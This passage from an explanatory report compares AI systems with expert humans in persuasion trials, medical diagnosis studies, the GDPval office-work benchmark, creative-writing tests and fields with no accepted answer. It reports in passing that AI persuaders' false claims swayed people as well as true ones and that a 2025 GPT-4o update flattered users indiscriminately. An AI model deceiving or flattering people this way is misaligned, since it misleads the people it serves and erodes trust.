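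The last two leads in the table are not directly comparable. The 4.6-point lead is measured against the AI's average across three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead is measured against the AI's result in the coached debaters' experiment. Measured the second way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

One person could be far more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. But each debater had only about 20 conversations per experiment, and the statistical method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

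### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers added a slowed version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater before each reply and wrote messages of about the same length. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7). Even this result may slightly overstate the AI's performance, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7, which gave it more chances to make its case.

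The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is limited evidence that making more claims persuades people, because it rests on only 13 averages and groups that make more claims may differ in other ways. The participants' ratings also support this explanation, however. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learnt by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7.

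Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated system and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The trial therefore shows which persuader is more effective, but a persuader could have done well in it while making false claims.

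The typed format also favored the AI. A coached debater took 110 seconds to write 59 words, which most people can say aloud in under half a minute, and no listener can take in 294 words in a second. In speech, the AI would lose most of its speed advantage, and a person's voice and manner might matter more. The persuaders and participants were strangers, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

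### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of almost 15 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

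Canvassers normally work face to face, so typing probably cost them more than it cost the debaters.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A campaign that talked to voters once, months before an election, would gain little from using the AI, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

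### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which these experiments don't test directly. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and a £1 loss is even smaller than the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered too little to matter. They could also object that the debaters worked alone instead of in teams and that the website blocked copying and pasting. A team with a very simple tool, a library of prepared paragraphs, could have sent long messages within seconds and might have closed much of the gap.

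The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which assumes that speed brings little advantage in persuasion. In typed conversation, it was possible to score at least four points higher than well-prepared champions, and speed seems to explain nearly all of that difference.

It is less clear whether the same advantage would help a machine talk someone into harming themselves. It might, because false claims worked about as well as true ones in these experiments, and a machine can write them just as quickly. If people respond to good reasons, though, writing faster shouldn't help much, because there are few good reasons to follow bad advice.

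### Where a medical answer comes from

Medicine is harder to score than it seems. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, but someone has to find out which, and a study's answer key can come from several sources.

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, is often the best available check on a diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on the judgement of the radiologist or dermatologist being tested. But doctors biopsy only what looks suspicious to them. If a machine spots a tumour that every doctor overlooked, there may be no biopsy to confirm it, and the study may count the correct answer as a false alarm.

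Waiting can reveal missed cancers, since many eventually cause symptoms. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues, at Google, compared an AI with six radiologists on 500 mammograms, checking their judgments against biopsies from roughly the following two years. The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better than all six. The later course of an illness is a poorer guide to the correct diagnosis when treatment changes it. If a patient takes antibiotics and recovers, nobody learns whether the infection was bacterial or would have cleared up anyway.

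Some studies take the published diagnoses of difficult cases as the correct answers. These diagnoses are reliable because they usually rest on a biopsy, culture or other decisive test. But journals choose cases for being unusual, so they don't represent typical patients.

Where none of this is available, researchers often ask a panel of doctors and take the majority view as correct.

### The limit set by a panel's labels

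A panel is in the same position as the birdwatcher whose own answers became the answer key. It scores 100% by definition, so no machine can beat it. The effect on the machine's score is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the panel is right in a share p of cases, the machine is right in a share a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

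measured score = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If the panel is right 90% of the time and the machine 98%, the machine's measured score is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 88.4%. Even a perfect machine would score only 90%. A program that copied the panel, mistakes included, would score 100% while being right 90% of the time.

A study of retinal photographs illustrates what a panel could miss. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues, also at Google, trained a program to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, which eye doctors did not know how to do. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the program could tell which was which about 97% of the time. The researchers could measure this because they had the patients' recorded sex. If eye doctors had labeled the photographs by looking at them, the labels would have been little better than guesses, and a perfect program would have scored about 50%.

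Panels are still useful for comparing a machine with individual doctors, as long as the panel is more accurate than any of those doctors. Researchers can also give the panel information that the machine doesn't get, such as later scans or laboratory results. The panel's answers are then based on better evidence than the machine has, so a high score is a stronger sign that the machine is accurate.

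### Microsoft's diagnostic system

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The published diagnosis served as the correct answer. Earlier tests had mostly given the AI a complete summary of the case, but here the human or machine began with two or three sentences and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. One case began with a 29-year-old woman who had a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding near her tonsils.

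A language model with the full case file revealed each finding only when the player asked for it. If a player ordered a test not in the file, the model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the player was on the wrong track. A second model graded the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or better meant that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis, and counted as correct. Doctors regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the second model on five, mostly because they found it too strict.

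MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests and a fifth checks for consistency. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% with settings that favoured accuracy over cost, while doctors diagnosed 20% correctly. King and Nori (2025) announced the result in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* and described the system's rate as more than four times that of experienced physicians.

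These doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but they were generalists. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, joked that the AI was smarter than doctors, or at least than doctors "with limited resources". The doctors tested had no textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, and few would work that way on a baffling case.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 dealt with part of this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Letting the doctors look things up therefore reduced the ratio of the machine's score to theirs from about 4 to 2.3. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The Express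 Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that the doctors were general physicians. A hospital would normally pass the journal's cases to specialists or to a team from several departments, and IT之家 points out that the comparison included neither.

Much of the accuracy came from the underlying models. In 2025, o3 alone scored 78.6%, but its estimated cost was $7,850 per case, mostly because it ordered so many tests. Adding the five roles raised the score by only about one point but cut the cost to $2,397. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

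*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a case that shows how the roles can help. A patient with weak legs had been falling for months, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and had lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated a nerve disorder and then diagnosed a vague mixture of causes. Given the same case, MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and ate little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

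Memorisation could also explain high scores. In 2025 the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended. By October 2026 all 304 cases had been public for more than a year. Newer models may have been trained on the solutions, so unpublished cases would test them better.

### Records from a Boston emergency department

Another paper in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of real patients. An early version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes five experiments that compared an AI with hundreds of physicians on written cases. The researchers then gave the AI and board-certified doctors the records of randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. Both gave second opinions on each patient at arrival, after the first examination by a doctor, and at admission to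 hospital. The AI did better in every experiment.

The model was a 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, so current models would probably do even better. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it worked from written documentation alone. A doctor at the bedside also sees how ill the patient looks, and someone had to examine the patient and write the notes the model read. In NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), study co-author Adam Rodman doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

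Physicians graded the answers in the written cases. Some questions asked how to manage a patient. As with other panels, the graders might have marked the AI down for proposing a better plan than they would have thought of. Earlier work on medical chatbots also relied on doctors' ratings. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* describes a comparison in which 149 actors played patients and consulted either primary care doctors or a Google model by text. Doctors who reviewed the conversations preferred the model on 28 of 32 qualities. Because the patients were actors, the study could not show which advice would have helped real patients more.

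Neither *Science* paper compared the AI with the best specialists. Microsoft's doctors were generalists, and the Boston doctors were qualified physicians giving opinions on whichever patients arrived. McKinney and colleagues used six radiologists, but they are unlikely to include the world's best readers of mammograms. A best-human baseline for the journal's cases would be a hospital's own rare-disease team, with its usual references and the same budget for tests. Such a team might still lose, given the large gap between 36% and 83%, but probably by much less.

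### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

Randomized trials can also measure the effects of using AI in ordinary care. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or one with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Each mammogram then went to one radiologist, or to two if its risk score was among the highest. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

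The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next appointment. The readers either missed these cancers or they grew quickly after the screening, and no panel has to decide who was right. The results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
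| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The difference in interval cancers is small enough to be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than the usual procedure, which was its aim. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening. If all of those would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Chance may explain some of the shortfall, but many of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms later or never. The share of cancers found at screening rises whether the extra cancers are dangerous or harmless. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a woman's life, while treating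 a harmless one exposes her to surgery or radiation for no benefit.

MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, both with radiologists in charge. The radiologists were specialists at the task, unlike the generalists in Microsoft's study, but the trial doesn't show how the software alone would compare with the best of them.

### Accurate diagnosis and better health

A correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it leads to better treatment. If the disease has no cure, or the doctor would have given the same drug anyway, the patient gains little.

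Survival figures can also be misleading. Suppose a woman's cancer will kill her at 70 whatever anyone does. She survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, and six if screening finds it at 64, but she dies at the same age. Researchers avoid this error by counting deaths among everyone they assigned to each group, including people who were never diagnosed.

Trials that test whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer have to be very large. Suppose 2 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer during the trial under the usual procedure, and AI prevents a tenth of those deaths, or 0.2 per 1,000 women. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the trial would need about 380,000 women in each group, roughly seven times as many as MASAI had.

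Emergency care offers quicker answers because researchers can count deaths and return visits within weeks. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently. The study will test how well the system assesses real patients, but not whether it makes them healthier. To test that, the hospital would have to let the system's advice affect the care of some randomly chosen patients and compare their health with that of the other patients.

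## Work graded blind by experts and readers

Business plans and short stories have no outcome that researchers can count as quickly as a hospital can count recoveries. To compare a machine's work with a person's, researchers usually have to ask people which is better.

The standard method is *blind pairwise comparison*. A grader gets the task instructions and two finished pieces of work, without knowing who made which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The machine's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins. Choosing between two pieces avoids the problem that one grader's seven out of ten may be another's five.

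Hiding the source matters because some people object to work just for being machine-made. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* describes an experiment in which participants could not reliably tell AI art from human art but liked the AI images more.

### Office work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to professional work. It covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, including accountants, lawyers and software developers. Within each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, these are the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer.

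Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. One accounting task is to prepare a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. At least three reviewers checked each task. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

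OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and recruited other experts in the same occupations to grade them. Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work. A comparison typically took more than an hour. The graders weren't perfectly blind, because Claude's work was often in the first person and Grok's occasionally included the name Grok.

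Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons in 2025. By December of that year, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines that figure with sample tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro as of April 2026.

These percentages include ties, so a machine that tied every time would score 100%. Epoch AI therefore lists wins separately where it can. The human baseline is one attempt by one experienced professional, which is a weaker standard than the best work in the occupation. But that professional had the advantage of having written the request and knowing exactly what it meant.

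The requests are also much clearer than those most people get at work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. A win rate counts all losses equally, however bad the work is. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 3% of its losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

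GDPval provides little evidence about any single profession. A model's result for lawyers, for example, rests on five tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports scores of 60 to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, but these are not win rates against professionals.

There is some evidence from outside the test. A study of OpenAI's business customers found that use of the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

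In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models on harder professional tasks. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, so they drew theirs from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%.

### What imperfect graders can detect

Suppose a machine's work is better than the professional's on every single task, and each grader spots the better piece 70% of the time. The machine then wins only 70% of the comparisons. If three graders judge each pair independently and the majority decides, the better piece wins when all three are right or exactly two are:

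0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If each grader prefers the machine's work 70% of the time when it is better, a majority vote of five graders would raise this to 84%, and a hundred would bring it close to 100%. This works only if the graders make different mistakes. If 30% of the tasks depend on a point of law that none of them knows, and they all prefer the version that gets it wrong, the machine wins 70% of the time however many graders there are.

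Improvements that graders can't perceive don't raise a machine's win rate. If a second machine's contracts also prevented disputes that no living lawyer would foresee, its win rate would be the same as the first machine's, or might even be lower, since an unfamiliar clause can look like a mistake. On the Elo scale, a 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so no machine judged by single graders of this kind could appear to have a larger lead.

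Imperfect grading also understates smaller leads, by the same arithmetic that limits scores against a panel of doctors. If a machine did better on three-quarters of the tasks and worse on the rest, these graders would prefer its work in only 60% of single comparisons.

How good are GDPval's graders? Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half a point when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is not very high, since graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. Leaving ties aside, two independent graders who are each right with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

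q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives q of about 82%. A machine that was always better would therefore win about 82% of single comparisons. This is only a rough estimate. Experts may share mistakes, which would make them less accurate than their agreement suggests, and they agree more when one piece is obviously better. But GPT-5.5's 84.9%, with ties included, is already in the region where a test with such graders can't register much more.

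In OpenAI's April figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary version, although it costs six times as much to use and is meant to be more accurate. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly below GPT-5.4. With 220 tasks, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The Pro versions may also be no better at this kind of work, or they may be better in ways the grading doesn't detect.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their test has no upper limit, because they can replace the human work with a strong model's and keep comparing models. That would remove the limit set by the human baseline, but graders would still have to recognise the better of two pieces when both may be better than anything the graders could produce.

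### Poems and literary prose

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked an early version of ChatGPT for poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and used the first ones it wrote. They then asked 1,634 people which poems a human had written. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed at random.

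That small shortfall means readers did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Other readers rated the AI poems higher for overall quality, though ratings fell when people were told that a poem came from AI. Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Few critics would conclude from these ratings that a 2022-era chatbot wrote better than Dickinson. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews studies of poems, faces and videos in which people were close to chance at spotting the machine's work even when they felt sure.

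*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and ordinary readers in an experiment. It recruited writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) from leading programmes. The MFA is the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words on specified content, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

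In the first condition, the models got the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was to imitate, which they did for 30 of the authors. The judges were 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated readers. The table shows how often they chose the AI's passage. (The figures for the first condition follow from the published odds ratios.)

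| | MFA writers | College-educated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI: better written | 27% | 57% |
| AI trained on the author's books: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| AI trained on the author's books: better written | 58% | 70% |

In the first condition, the two groups of judges disagreed about who wrote better. After the extra training, both groups preferred the machine, though the MFA writers did so by a smaller margin.

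The MFA writers may have disliked the prompted passages because the writing was bad, or because they recognised it as a machine's. An AI detector flagged 97% of these passages, and the higher a passage's detector score, the less often the MFA writers chose it. Ordinary readers' choices depended much less on the score. A high density of clichés explained about a sixth of the score's effect on the MFA writers. After the extra training, the machine won a comparison that was much closer to blind, since the detector flagged only 3% of its passages.

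The MFA writers were a strong baseline for emerging talent, but not the best possible. The next step would be to compare the trained AI with unfamiliar passages by Han Kang herself. Imitation also suits a model that has just been trained on every book an author wrote, and 450 words is too short to build a plot. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so newer ones might do better in both conditions.

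### Length, polish and flattery

A machine can win comparisons without doing better work if graders reward something that merely correlates with quality, such as length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) had an AI judge compare a model's usual answers with those it gave when asked to write more or less. Asking for longer answers raised the model's win rate from 50% to 64%, and asking for brief ones cut it to 23%. Longer answers can be more useful, so this may not all be bias. Researchers could test for bias by padding answers with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the win rate rises.

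Good presentation also helps work win comparisons. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, yet Claude won more comparisons overall. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt that told it to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude matched or beat professionals on 48% of PowerPoint tasks but only 14% of those that called for plain text. The tasks came from different occupations, so the gap isn't purely an effect of layout. Layout also matters to clients, but a grader with limited time can see a handsome chart at once and may need an hour to find a wrong number in the spreadsheet behind it.

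Fluent prose has a similar effect. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of human and AI texts. Readers rated the AI's text higher in three pairs, where the human text had typos and unfinished sentences. In six pairs there was no difference. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters preferred the AI's title for a medical paper over the published one in 62% of comparisons. A rater can judge a title's appeal in seconds but has to know the paper to judge its accuracy.

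Flattery is mainly a problem when the person who asked for the work also grades it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas indiscriminately, and withdrew it within days. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who tried the update before its release had liked it. A grader with no stake in the idea is harder to flatter, which is a reason to prefer GDPval's procedure to votes by a chatbot's own users. Stanford HAI also notes that a model's standing on Arena, a popular ranking based on such votes, may partly reflect adaptation to that platform.

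### Models as graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. OpenAI built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access or handling sounds other than speech poorly. It agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own writing.

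Using judges from several companies should reduce that problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judge GDPval comparisons and found that any two agreed 72 to 77% of the time. That is slightly more often than human experts do, although the two studies calculated agreement differently. But models trained on much the same text may share biases, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

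Artificial Analysis runs the 220 tasks with models as judges and converts the results into Elo ratings, according to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed ratings from an earlier version for the model's July launch: 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 962 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human professionals' work scored roughly 1,000 on that version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

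If that is right, the Elo formula predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 99% against the professionals. It predicts 94% for GPT-5.5, which had won or tied 84.9% of the time in OpenAI's figures, and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had won or tied 67.3%. Some of the difference may come from the tools each test gave the models, but the model judges clearly did not reproduce the earlier results. Most of the matches behind such ratings are between models, so the gap between the models and the professionals is partly extrapolated. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, objected to both the use of AI judges and the unclear human rating.

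Model judges could in principle detect merits that people miss. But someone would have to show that the model was right when it disagreed with the experts, and for most of this work the only check is the judgment of more experts.

### When readers' preference is the right answer

All this assumes that one piece really is better and that graders try, imperfectly, to spot it. For some work that assumption may be wrong. If a thriller exists to entertain its readers and they enjoy the machine's version more, that may be all it means for the machine's version to be better. On this view, a win rate directly measures what matters, and the machine's lead can't exceed what readers perceive, because a merit that no reader notices doesn't add to anyone's enjoyment.

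Disagreement between graders can reflect error or differences in taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On which prompted passage was better written, agreement was 0.41 among the MFA writers and 0.08 among the ordinary readers. If there is a right answer, the ordinary readers were very bad at finding it. But they may simply have liked different things, in which case a survey of 516 people can still measure which version more of them would choose.

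Publishers and courts have reasons to care about that number. Training a model on one author and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the MFA writers would have charged, though this excludes the work of turning the text into a coherent book. US judges deciding whether copying is fair use consider its effect on the market for the original, so what readers will buy matters even if critics dislike the prose.

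The argument is convincing for entertainment, but not for most of the tasks in GDPval. A client may like a contract that later fails in court, and an engineering drawing has to produce a part that fits. Preferences in these cases are predictions of how well the work will do its job, and they can be wrong. The same is true of moral advice, which people can welcome and later regret.

Even for fiction, a researcher has to choose whose preference to measure and when. The MFA writers and the ordinary readers gave opposite verdicts on the same kind of passage, and neither group is the right judge unless the author was writing for it. Readers who prefer one 450-word extract to another may also not keep that preference over 400 pages. Researchers could give people whole books and record which ones they finish, recommend to friends or buy a sequel to. But readers' opinions can take longer to change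 than any experiment lasts. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly while Herman Melville was alive, and readers came to admire it decades after his death.

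## Valued work with no accepted answer

For some of the work people value most, including moral advice, national strategy and art, no later event reliably shows who did better, the way a court case can show that a client chose the weaker of two contracts. The reasons differ between fields, and so does what researchers can still test.

### Four reasons for a missing verdict

Ethics and much of philosophy have no agreed standard for a right answer. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, about 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and about 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. A machine's answer to a hard moral question could be right under one of these theories and wrong under the others.

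*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a *conceptual* question as one with no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. Such questions often come mixed with others that do have answers. For example, whether a voting rule is fair is a conceptual question, but mathematics can settle whether a list of requirements for voting rules contradicts itself.

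Answers to long-range policy questions often come too late. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with later temperatures, and 14 were after the team adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. Some of these projections took decades to check, and after that long nobody would still be using an AI system tested this way. How much people in 1970 should have paid to prevent warming also can't be settled from temperature records, because it depends on how to weigh one generation's interests against another's.

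In strategy and leadership, people see what followed a decision but not what would have followed a different one. General Dwight Eisenhower postponed the D-Day landings by a day because of bad weather, then went ahead on 6 June 1944 when forecasters expected a brief improvement. A severe storm struck about two weeks later, when the tides were next suitable. Historians can therefore tell from weather records that a longer delay would have gone badly, but they have no such evidence on whether landing somewhere else would have saved lives.

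Strategy is easier to test when many people face similar decisions. In a 2023 trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on GPT-4, and gave the others an ordinary business guide. The adviser had no effect on average, but businesses that were already doing well gained from it and struggling ones did worse. GPT-4 is now old, but researchers could repeat the trial with a newer model or with the best human consultants. They can't run such a trial on a decision that a single government makes once.

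Art can change the standard people judge it by. When Claude Monet showed *Impression, Sunrise* in Paris in 1874, the critic Louis Leroy used the title to mock the whole group of painters. Viewers later learned from their pictures to value loose brushwork and passing effects of light. A panel of experts in 1874 would probably have preferred something more conventional and given a high score to a machine that agreed with them.

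Tests of artistic judgement still depend on panels of experts. *DesignTaste* (2026) mentions Teresa Amabile's 1982 method, in which people who know a field judge creative work independently. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) treats the majority vote of expert raters as the correct answer. It also asks models to judge the same two works by the taste of a particular era or circle. A model could do well by knowing what Parisian critics liked in 1874, but a test written in 1874 could not have included the taste of 1900. Technical skill is easier to check, for example whether a singer hits the note or a drawing is in correct perspective.

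### Where human experts do well

Older research on human experts suggests how good the best people in these fields are likely to be. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members had done in earlier studies. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters had done well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts had done badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Shanteau attributed much of this to the task, since experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recur, and when they learn how their judgements turned out.

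Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started on opposite sides of a dispute about intuitive judgement. Kahneman had spent a career documenting its errors. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and knew of research on nurses who noticed infections in premature babies before blood tests detected them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds.

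A weather forecaster gets feedback every morning, but a philosopher who advises someone to forgive a brother may never hear what happened. Even if the two brothers are later miserable, that doesn't settle whether forgiving was right. A head of state makes only a few major strategic decisions, each in different circumstances.

This research suggests that in fields with no accepted answers, the best humans may perform far below what is possible, because they have had so little chance to learn from their mistakes. A machine trained on the same field would lack the same feedback, and nobody could easily tell if it did better. It would need to learn good judgement from fields that do have feedback, and that judgement would have to carry over to the field without it.

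### How a novice can choose between experts

Someone deciding whether to trust a machine over a human expert has a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman described in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice can't evaluate their reasons directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

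Most of these are weak. An expert who answers every objection quickly and smoothly may know the subject or may just be skilled at debate. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI could out-argue champion debaters, and its false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones. Goldman also notes that extra supporters add little if they have all adopted one teacher's opinion. Agreement among ten language models trained on much the same text may add little for the same reason.

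Goldman thinks the past record may be the best evidence, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. A novice can't calculate when an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

A record on questions with checkable answers is a good way to judge an adviser on long-range policy who also makes forecasts about next year. It is less helpful in ethics. A machine with an excellent record on eclipses, proofs and elections has shown that it reasons well about facts, which is relevant because moral questions often depend on facts. But if two people agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to eat meat, the machine's record gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

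### Perceived moral expertise

The best-known comparison of a machine with a moral expert measured readers' opinions of the advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

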